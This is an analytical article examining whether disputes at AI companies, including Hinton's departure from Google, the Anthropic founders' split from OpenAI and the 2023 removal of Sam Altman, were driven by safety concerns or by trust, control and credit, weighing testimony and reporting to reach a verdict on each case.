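# When AI company disputes are read as safety disputes, and what this does to the AI safety field

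## What it means to read a company dispute as a safety dispute

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including criminal misuse and systems that people can no longer control. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so these safety staff depend on employers who also need customers, investors and a lead over their rivals. When safety staff quarrel with management or resign, or when their companies get into disputes with others, journalists and commentators often describe the event as a conflict between safety and profit.

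Six conflicts did the most to shape that picture: the departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI in 2020, the removal of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, the exits of safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026. In some of them, later evidence points mainly to honesty, control, credit or contracts. In others, safety was one cause among several, and at least one remains unresolved. Getting the cause right matters for people who warn about AI risk, because the public and lawmakers judge a warning partly by the motives they see behind it.

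A safety reading explains a dispute as a clash between caution about AI risk and commercial ambition. A commercial reading treats the stated safety concern as cover for business or personal interest. Suppose a large AI company asks for strict licensing of powerful models, and a smaller rival replies that the large company just wants rules that only it can afford to meet. The rival is giving a commercial reading and alleging regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to serve its own interests.

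Either reading can be a misattribution, which here means that later evidence does not support its claim about the main cause. A misattribution can be made in good faith, as when a reporter with two days and three anonymous sources reaches a sensible conclusion that court records contradict years later. The cause it names may also have been real but less important than another.

Most disputes have several causes. A researcher might resign because managers gave promised computing power to another team, a competitor offered more money, and she thinks the company is reckless. It is more useful to ask which cause was decisive, meaning that the dispute would not have happened or gone nearly as far without it, than to ask whether safety "played a role". Nearly everyone at an AI company has views about AI risk, so safety will almost always have played some role.

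### Four questions and four findings

Four questions help to find the decisive cause:

1. What did the people who made the decision say at the time?
2. What did documents and sworn testimony later show?
3. Would the dispute probably have happened if both sides had held the same views on AI risk?
4. Who gained from each reading?

Public statements made during a dispute can't have been adjusted to fit how it turned out, but lawyers and press officers tend to review them, and people who may have to work together again leave things out. Private messages and board minutes usually deserve more weight because their writers were not addressing the public. Testimony under oath usually does too, because lying carries a penalty. Even so, lawsuits produce only the documents that lawyers asked for, and witnesses often have money or reputation at stake.

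The most useful question for telling a safety dispute from another kind of company dispute is whether it would have happened if both sides had shared the same views on risk. This is also the hardest question to answer, since nobody can rerun the dispute. Indirect evidence helps, such as whether the same people had already fallen out over matters unrelated to AI risk and whether colleagues with the same fears stayed.

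Disputes over honesty are especially hard to classify. Suppose an executive tells the board that a model passed a safety review that never took place. The dispute looks corporate because two people with identical views on AI risk could still fall out over the lie, but the directors may have cared about the lie because it concerned safety. It is fair to call such a case mixed, unless the directors would have acted on the executive's other falsehoods alone.

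Asking who gained helps identify whose testimony needs support from other sources and explain why one version of events spread faster than another. It doesn't directly reveal the cause of the dispute, because a true account can be as useful to someone as a false one.

The answers lead to one of four findings. A dispute is mainly about safety if it probably would not have happened without a disagreement over AI risk. It is mainly corporate if it probably would have happened anyway, over matters such as control, money, credit, honesty or contract terms. It is mixed if both kinds of cause were necessary, or if one explains the break and the other explains its timing or bitterness. It is undetermined if the important documents are still private, or if the only witnesses are the parties and they contradict each other.

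### A short example: Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, underlies today's chatbots. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* published Cade Metz's interview with him and reported that he had left Google. The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton* reprinted the newspaper's statement that he had joined "a growing chorus of critics" who say that technology companies are "racing toward danger" with their new AI products.

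Hinton objected on Twitter the same day, in a post that Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduced in full. He wrote that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google." He said he had left to speak about "the dangers of AI" without having to consider the effect on the company, and added that Google had "acted very responsibly".

The sentence in the *Times* places Hinton among critics of the companies in general. A reader who has just learned that he quit Google could easily infer that he left to attack it, though the sentence doesn't state this. But in the same interview, Hinton said that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology, as Prakash (2023) reported in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*. She also noted that he had not signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a halt to developing more advanced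 systems.

In other interviews that week, Hinton gave more varied reasons than either the article or his own post suggested. Lazarus met him ten minutes after the *Times* broke the news. In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), Hinton called his reasons "complicated" and listed three. He was 75 and found the technical work harder and harder. He wanted to tell the public how responsible Google had been, which would be more believable once he had left. And he wanted to escape the self-censorship he thought inevitable for any employee, even one whose employer gives no instructions about what to say. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* reports that he gave much the same reasons, including that it was "time to retire". Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, thanked him for a decade of contributions and did not mention a quarrel.

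No lawsuit followed, so there is no sworn testimony, and the later evidence is Hinton's own recollections. In an oral history recorded by the University of Edinburgh (2024), he said that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn about AI. A year later he told the podcast host Steven Bartlett, in a transcript from The Singju Post (2025), that he left mainly because he wanted to retire at 75, but that he chose the exact date so he could speak freely about AI safety at a conference run by *MIT Technology Review*. This fits the timing of Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, which reported his speech at that conference two days after the *Times* article. Hinton also told Bartlett that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety in whatever way he liked.

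The weakness of this evidence is that nearly all of it comes from one man describing his own motives, and his emphasis changed over time. In his 2023 post he mentioned only the wish to speak, while in later interviews he put age first. But age already came first in the list he gave Lazarus on the day of the announcement, so he did not invent that reason afterwards. He was also willing to criticise the industry. He complained to Bartlett that big companies must try to maximise profits, which is "not what you want from the people developing this stuff". In the same conversation he defended Google's decision to hold back its early chatbots, but he acknowledged that Google might have done so to protect its reputation, which would make its caution partly commercial.

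If Google's leaders had shared all of Hinton's fears, he would still have been 75 and struggling with programming, and he would probably have left at around the same time. He would also still have felt awkward about saying things that might damage Google while he was on its payroll. But without his fears about AI, he would have had no reason to time his exit to a conference, and few newspapers would have covered it as they did.

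The story of a clash between Hinton and Google gave people who thought the AI companies were reckless a famous defector. The correction helped Google, which now had praise from someone it no longer employed. Hinton said openly that he wanted his praise of the company to be more credible, so the benefit to Google isn't evidence of a hidden motive.

He left because of his age, but he left when he did, and publicly, because he wanted to warn about AI. The claim that he left to attack Google is wrong, and he and Google seem to have had no dispute.

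DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported his correction the next day. Two days after that, Fortune (2023) reported that he had resigned "specifically to share his concerns" about AI. This was close to what he had posted, but it left out his age, so it gave only one reason for his resignation, as the story he had corrected did.

### OpenAI's structure and effective altruism

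Google is a conventional company with shareholders, and its legal form gave outsiders no reason to expect a struggle between safety and profit. OpenAI's founders, by contrast, set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. In the founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that donors had committed $1 billion and that the work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day later, quoted a statement on OpenAI's website that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The announcement on OpenAI's website today has "as possible", without the word "safely". The difference is small, but it is a good reason to prefer copies from the period as evidence of what people originally intended.

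The money was not enough, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars, largely in computing power and staff, and was creating a for-profit arm, which it called a "capped-profit" company, to raise them (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the largest backer, putting in $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School, but it received no seat on the nonprofit's board.

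That board controlled the whole enterprise. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that the company's duty to its mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the profit-making arm, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written during the crisis over Altman's removal in November 2023, described a board that could halt the company's work on general intelligence and whose explicit job was to put safe development ahead of money. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written to oppose a later restructuring, went further and argued that the nonprofit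 had a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors.

OpenAI changed these arrangements in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission alongside profit, and its investors now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the corporation's directors. When the change took effect, the foundation owned 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft owned about 27 percent.

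For most of the period of OpenAI's best-known disputes, the company had one body responsible for the mission and another that had to earn money. Outsiders could therefore assume that one side of a dispute stood for safety and the other for commerce before they knew what the dispute was about. But a board with a safety mandate also has the ordinary duties of any board, and it can disagree with a chief executive about those.

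Outsiders could also use ties to effective altruism as a shortcut for reading a company dispute as a safety dispute. Effective altruism is a philosophy and a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited money and time, and its supporters often look for causes that other donors neglect. Platformer noted that effective altruist groups were early funders of research into the long-term consequences of AI, well before chatbots made the subject popular. Many people in AI safety have therefore worked for the movement, taken its money or shared its ideas, though people can worry about AI without belonging to it.

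Effective altruism's reputation collapsed in 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the best-known effective altruists and had set out to get rich as fast as possible so he could give the money away. He defrauded FTX's customers of billions of dollars. Critics of AI safety could now treat a person's link to effective altruism as a reason to distrust their judgment, whatever that person had said about AI, while sympathisers could see it as a sign that the person acted from sincere concern about AI risk.

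People could draw both inferences a year later about OpenAI, where two of the six directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the movement. Their background is fair evidence of what they thought about AI risk, but much weaker evidence of why the whole board made any particular decision.

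## The 2020 split between OpenAI and Anthropic's founders

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left the company at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and about a dozen colleagues. He had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the model behind ChatGPT, and Daniela had managed engineers and recruiting. Most of the group left between December 2020 and January 2021, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Their new company, Anthropic, appeared in California's public records on 3 February. In May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million and described itself as "an AI safety and research company".

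The *Financial Times* covered the announcement the same day in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021). According to two people familiar with the split, the schism "followed differences over the group's direction" after OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 (quoted in Matuschak's research notes, *Anthropic AI*, 2023).

That carefully worded sentence puts the Microsoft deal before the quarrel, but it leaves open whether the people who left objected to the money, the terms or the way Altman had negotiated the deal, and it doesn't mention safety. But Anthropic called itself a safety company, and readers could easily combine that with the deal into a story about cautious researchers who walked out when OpenAI turned commercial. AI Business encouraged this reading by writing that OpenAI could now be seen as "something of a Microsoft vassal".

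### The quarrels inside OpenAI

In late March 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published a much fuller account, an investigation by Altman biographer Keach Hagey that the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted. Hagey had interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. She wrote that the founders left "over concerns about safety", but also because of personal wounds and struggles over power and credit.

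Many of the quarrels involved Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its president. He had worked with Daniela Amodei at the payments company Stripe, and he often visited the San Francisco house she shared with her brother, Dario, and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy linked to effective altruism. In early 2016 the three men argued there about how to build AI. Brockman thought AI developers had to tell the whole American public what was coming. Dario and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to publicize the boldest forecasts, and Dario said he would tell the government first.

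Dario joined OpenAI a few months later. In autumn 2017 Brockman suggested that OpenAI could raise money by selling artificial general intelligence to governments. When Dario asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Dario thought this was close to treason and considered resigning. Both arguments were about how to handle a dangerous technology, and both happened well before the Microsoft deal.

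The later disputes that Hagey describes were mostly about authority. In 2017 OpenAI dismissed 10 to 20 percent of its 60 staff, which Dario thought needlessly cruel. Early the next year he and Altman agreed that employees had lost faith in Brockman and in Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Dario said he would stay if those two were not in charge, and Altman promised they would not be. Dario then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if they ever thought he was doing a bad job.

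Brockman then wanted to work on the language models, after Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series. Dario, the research director, refused to have him on the project. Daniela, who led it with Radford, offered to step down if Altman insisted on including Brockman. At a staff meeting, Dario listed his objections to Brockman and said Radford didn't want to work with Brockman either. This mortified Radford, who felt the executives were using him in their own fight. Altman and Brockman gave way.

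Dario also felt that he got too little credit. He was angry in 2018 when he found out that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. When Altman promoted Dario to vice president the following year, Altman promised the board in an email that Dario would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In the same email, Altman wrote that Dario had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

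A few months later Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. He said another executive had told him, so Daniela fetched the executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him. By March 2020 he was asking his executives to review one another in writing. Brockman's review accused Daniela of inventing bureaucratic procedures to get her way, and she rebutted it point by point.

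When Dario was about to leave, Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. Dario said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

The only sworn evidence on such terms comes from the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, which lawyers took in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A lawyer read out part of a memo Sutskever wrote for OpenAI's board in 2023. In it, Sutskever faulted Altman for not taking a firm position when Dario wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he did not know precisely what Dario's conditions were, but that overall he thought they were unfair and Altman should have rejected them outright.

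Sutskever is not a neutral witness, because he was one of the two men Dario had wanted to keep out of charge and he still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified. The passage gives no date for the conditions, so they may not be the ones Dario set at the end of 2020. But Sutskever and Hagey's sources agree that Dario's terms were about his own authority and Brockman. Neither account mentions a demand for safety tests, a larger safety budget or slower releases.

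### The evidence that safety mattered

The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* noted that, according to Hagey, plenty of evidence supports the founders' own explanation, that OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. Her reporting did not expose that explanation as a cover story, though these scenes could leave that impression.

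In his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a memo contrasting two kinds of AI company. A market company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by building and selling products. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of artificial general intelligence. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. The memo is the closest thing to a statement of motive from the time, and it sets out a disagreement about what an AI company is for. It also shows that he did not object to commerce as such. However, he was about to start a rival company, which gave him good reason to describe the break in terms of principle.

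The journalist Karen Hao describes the same disagreement in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*. She writes that Anthropic's founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. Dario complained that Altman had not been open about the Microsoft deal and seemed compelled to tell people whatever would win their agreement, so that they discovered the truth too late. Dario thought this behaviour, which many people would call ordinary for a Silicon Valley executive, "could jeopardize the fate of humanity", in Hao's words, because of what Altman's company was building.

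### What Amodei has said about leaving

Dario Amodei's public explanations for the split have changed in emphasis over the years. In a March 2022 interview that Matuschak quotes, he said that he and his colleagues had been making a "focused bet" on larger models and safety within a larger organisation, and wanted an organisation devoted entirely to that bet. He gave a similar answer in July 2023, in a conversation that appears in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said the group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that safety needed separate work, and that its members "really trusted each other". He didn't criticise anyone at OpenAI in either answer.

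By early 2025 Dario Amodei was blunter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said OpenAI had claimed that it would build the technology in the right way, but "we didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". That summer, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he said he had left because he no longer believed the leaders were sincere, and not over technical disagreements. He had run the GPT-3 project, but others at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. He said it could not work to serve someone "whose motivations are not sincere, who's not an honest person".

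Dario Amodei's clearest statement about why he left OpenAI is in the Bloomberg Originals interview *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (June 2026). He confirmed that there had been disagreements about safety, but said "that alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said that dishonesty made it very hard to stay, as did the sense that people's values were not what they said they were. He saw no point in arguing with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

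Competition is an obvious possible cause of the shift in tone. In 2022 Anthropic was a small research company with no reason to start a dispute with OpenAI. By 2026 it was OpenAI's main rival, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and attacking Altman's honesty had become useful. But Amodei did not invent the distrust for this purpose. Hagey's sources describe it in episodes from 2018 to 2020, and Hao had reported it a year before the Bloomberg interview.

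Journalists gave incompatible accounts of why Dario Amodei left OpenAI. Miller (2026), in *Dario Amodei Reveals Trust Issues Behind Departure from OpenAI*, covered a podcast interview from the same month and wrote that he had left over a loss of trust in Altman "rather than the previously cited safety disagreements". Business Today reported that in the Bloomberg interview he had attributed his departure to concerns about safety and governance. Each outlet treated trust and safety as separate subjects and picked one.

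### Whether distrust was a safety concern

Someone who believes a company may build the most dangerous technology in history has good reason to care whether its chief executive tells the truth. But people in every industry resign because they don't trust their boss, and an employee who loses a power struggle may come to see the winner as a danger to the world.

The most direct test of whether distrust of a leader is a safety concern or an ordinary grievance is what the leader was dishonest about. If Altman misled Amodei about a safety study, a release or how much control Microsoft would have over OpenAI's models, the distrust was itself a safety concern. If Altman misled him about job titles and reporting lines, it was an ordinary grievance that fear of AI made more serious. The terms for staying also matter, because someone worried mainly about safety would probably ask for safeguards that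 would work whoever was in charge.

On both points, the known details suggest an ordinary grievance more than a safety dispute. In Hagey's account, trust broke down over who would be in charge and who had complained to the board. The Microsoft deal is the main exception, but Hao's chapter does not say exactly what Altman concealed about it. Amodei has mentioned safety studies and releases only in general terms. Having him report directly to the board might have been a safeguard, since the board's duty was to OpenAI's mission, but it would also have freed him from reporting to Altman.

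Applying the four questions from the previous section gives mixed results. Amodei's memo, the main document from the time, suggests a disagreement about safety and commerce. The later testimony is thin, but it suggests a dispute over control. The safety reading helped Anthropic, while a story about power and credit helps OpenAI because it makes a warning about the company's conduct look like an office feud.

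If everyone had held the same views on AI risk, Amodei would still have refused to work with Brockman and felt deceived by Altman, so he might well have left anyway. Personal conflict is a weaker explanation for why so many others went with him. Hagey describes no comparable feud for most of them, and they gave up jobs at a leading laboratory for a company with no product. Loyalty to the Amodeis and the hope of getting rich may have played a part, but a shared belief about safety better explains the kind of company they founded.

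The split was therefore partly a safety dispute. Views about AI risk best explain why a whole group left together to start a safety company, but distrust and rivalry best explain why Amodei could not stay. This finding is provisional because the full memo, the 2020 reviews and the exit negotiations are still private.

### What the safety reading did for Anthropic

The safety reading greatly benefited the new company. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and longtime funder of existential risk research, led its first funding round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for much effective altruist work on AI, according to the EA Forum. *Gods and Demons* describes how the growing AI safety community also supplied Anthropic with recruits, and how Anthropic presented itself as the principled company and OpenAI as gambling with humanity's future.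 The reputation also helped Anthropic keep staff. When Meta made lucrative offers to AI researchers in 2025, Amodei said that many of his employees had turned them down, some without speaking to Mark Zuckerberg, because Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission".

Amodei said in the 2023 Fortune interview that many early clients were businesses that cared about a model not behaving unpredictably or making facts up. A company known for caution could sell to such clients more easily, even if they had no opinion on human extinction. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that a more responsible practice is "also a competitive advantage" until rivals copy it, after which Anthropic has to find a new one. Hagey reports that by 2026 Anthropic's staff called their brand strategy the "healthy alternative", and Amodei had compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco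 companies that knowingly sold a harmful product.

This invites a commercial reading, and the interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations told Amodei that a cynic would say the mission was all marketing. He answered with two commercial sacrifices Anthropic had made. Just before ChatGPT appeared, it had held back the first version of its chatbot, Claude, for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. It had also funded research into the inner workings of models for years before that work had any commercial value. Such sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than slogans are, though the account of them is Amodei's own.

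Anthropic's reputation is also fragile to the extent that it rests on Amodei's integrity. When the company filed to go public in October 2026, Fortune reported that it listed his reputation among the risks to investors. Fortune also estimated that each of the seven co-founders was worth about $14 billion, most of which they have promised to give away. Anyone who writes about why they left OpenAI will have to allow for how much money now depends on the explanation.

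### The complaint that the founders sped up AI

Some of the harshest critics of Anthropic's founders are in the AI safety community. They accept that the founders were worried about AI, but argue that the founders did more than almost anyone to speed up its development. A majority of the seven co-founders co-wrote the January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to grow the models gradually, but he argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and delay the release, so that it would have time to make the model safe before careless competitors caught up. After OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, however, DeepMind put more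 resources into large language models, and researchers at Meta asked their managers to do the same.

According to The Decoder, Amodei's defence is that GPT-2 and GPT-3 grew out of safety research. He and his future co-founders had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to control AI systems. The technique trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, but it did not work on the small models of the time, so they needed bigger ones. The critics reply that the same technique made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. *Gods and Demons* supports this, listing scaling laws and human feedback among the safety projects that later brought OpenAI commercial success.

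The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened if the founders had not built GPT-3. If another company would soon have built it anyway, the founders lost little by building it first and gained some influence over how others used it. The critics point out that Google, which had invented the underlying technology, did not fully commit to it until ChatGPT alarmed its leaders in late 2022. They conclude that the founders brought the race forward by years.

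The story that spread in 2021, that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft drove Amodei out, needs correcting. He made heavy use of that deal, since the supercomputer he wanted for GPT-3 came from Microsoft as part of its investment. He has also said that OpenAI's leaders shared his belief in scaling. In 2020 both camps wanted to build powerful models quickly, but they disagreed about who should control them, how to release them and whether Altman could be trusted with them.

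## Why OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023

Three years after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, OpenAI's directors also decided that they could not trust Sam Altman. They dismissed him as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023, and on the following Tuesday they agreed to take him back.

The nonprofit board had shrunk from nine members to six after three left and were not replaced. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent directors: Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the board to remove any director without warning or a formal meeting, so Sutskever and the three independent directors had enough votes to remove Altman.

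### The five days

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call that Friday, minutes before it took effect. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned from the company within hours.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, according to Sutskever's October 2025 testimony in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed the merger. He was very unhappy about it, but the other directors were more supportive. The talks soon ended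 because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

On Sunday night the directors told staff in a memo that they stood by their decision, as Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out of CEO role* reported. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign if the board stayed. They included Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. On Tuesday the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. D'Angelo kept his seat on an interim board of three, joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair and the economist Larry Summers.

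### The first explanations

In its announcement on the Friday, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its ability to do its job (OpenAI, 2023). The directors gave no examples, but added that they remained committed to OpenAI's mission. Readers could take this commitment as a formality or as a hint that Altman had put the mission at risk.

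Journalists soon offered more specific explanations, two of which appear in Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed source, reported that Altman and the board had disagreed about commercialisation, AI safety and the speed of development. The Information reported that Sutskever had told staff that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's ability to supervise the development of AI. Sutskever's complaint about supervision was much closer to what the board had announced than the policy disagreement Bloomberg's source described.

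Shear (2023) addressed the question in a statement on X at 1 a.m. on Monday, a few hours after he accepted the job. He wrote that he had checked the board's reasons before accepting and that "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He called its reasoning "completely different from that" and said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

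Shear's remark about commercialisation is stronger evidence than his denial, because directors who had dismissed Altman for selling AI too eagerly were unlikely to choose a successor who insisted on their support for selling it. When he made the denial, Shear had only the directors' word for their motives, and he needed to keep customers and staff calm. Some readers argued that he would have left out the word "specific" if safety had played no part. That is a reasonable way to read a statement by someone choosing his words carefully, but it is hard to reconcile with the broad denial in the rest of the sentence.

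### The WilmerHale review

Shear had promised to hire an independent investigator, but Altman returned before Shear could do so, and the new board took over the task. In December 2023 Taylor and Summers chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, according to OpenAI (2023). The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the lawyers' findings. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development", the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. They found that the directors had acted within their powers but too quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor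 told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

The lawyers judged that the directors had dismissed Altman because they thought he had not been candid, as the board's announcement said. This finding does not show that the directors were right about him, and the summary does not describe the incidents they had in mind.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in telling customers that nobody had worried about the safety of its products. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. When OpenAI's lawyer asked, Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence but had been too removed from the investigation to judge it. OpenAI did not publish a full report, and *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that many employees and executives had expected one.

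The finding on product safety rules out only the idea that the directors dismissed Altman because they thought a particular product was dangerous. They could still have believed that he had given them false information about how OpenAI checked its products.

### The rumour about Q*

On 22 November 2023, just after the deal to bring Altman back, news outlets linked his dismissal to a secret OpenAI project called Q*. Sources inside the company described it as an attempt to make AI better at logic and mathematics, and it could reportedly solve problems at a grade-school level. According to these reports, shortly before the dismissal someone had raised concerns with the board about how Altman was handling the breakthrough and what it meant for safety.

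The rumour had some support. It came from people at OpenAI, the timing fitted, and a warning about a discovery would have explained why the directors acted so suddenly and said so little.

Later evidence is against the theory that a recent discovery led to Altman's removal. WilmerHale's lawyers, who had access to the documents and the former directors, ruled out product safety and the pace of development as causes. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so a discovery made shortly beforehand can't have given him the idea. Toner and McCauley did not cite a discovery in the explanations they later gave under oath.

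Someone may still have warned the board about Q*, but the rumour that this led to Altman's removal is wrong. Directors receive many warnings that do not lead them to dismiss anyone.

### What the directors accused Altman of

In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that two executives had reported "psychological abuse" and supplied screenshots as evidence.

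In March 2025, Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* how the quarrel became a crisis. In October 2023, Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman wanted her off the board. He told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave because of the paper, but McCauley had not said this. The blogger Zvi, summarising Hagey's findings in *OpenAI #12*, considered that this lie alone justified dismissing Altman, because he was using it to gain control of the board that was supposed to oversee him.

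Hagey also reported that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, later testified that this had upset her, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. The board could hardly oversee a company that released its best-known product without telling it, although directors do not usually approve every product and OpenAI may not have expected this one to become so important.

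Altman personally owned OpenAI's startup fund and had not told the directors, which raised a question about conflicts of interest. He said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons. Even if that is true, the directors needed to know about it to judge whether their chief executive had a financial stake in the company's decisions.

Other complaints were about how he ran the company. According to Zvi, Murati objected that Brockman, who reported to her, went to Altman whenever he disagreed with her. After she complained, Altman brought the head of human resources to their private meetings until she told him she would not share her feedback with the board. Altman also promised both Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research. The company lost months of work as a result, and Sutskever was left with a personal grievance as well as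 a professional one.

### The 52-page memo

Sutskever collected many of these complaints in a memo for the independent directors. He said in his deposition that one or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him to gather screenshots after earlier conversations about Altman. On the memo's first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He believed the right response was to dismiss Altman.

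Sutskever sent the 52-page memo as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He did not send Altman a copy because he thought that if Altman knew about the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman. He said he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which came when several directors left.

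OpenAI's lawyer found serious weaknesses in the memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had also repeated her claim that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had apparently heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever did not check it with him or speak to several other people whose experiences he described. He suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to some of them, but did not know whether anyone had.

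Sutskever did not withdraw his accusations under questioning. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that the process had been rushed because the directors were inexperienced. He still had financial ties to OpenAI, since his stake had grown in value and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. If these ties influenced his answers, they most likely made him kinder to Altman.

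Hagey's reporting helps explain why the directors said so little in November 2023. Much of their evidence came from Murati, and they wanted to protect her. But they asked her to replace Altman without telling her why they had dismissed him, and she soon joined the effort to bring him back.

### The trial and Altman's replies

Several people involved in the dismissal testified before a jury when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in spring 2026. The trial ended with a verdict for OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). In video testimony reported by Newsday, Toner said there had been "no one single cause". She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight.

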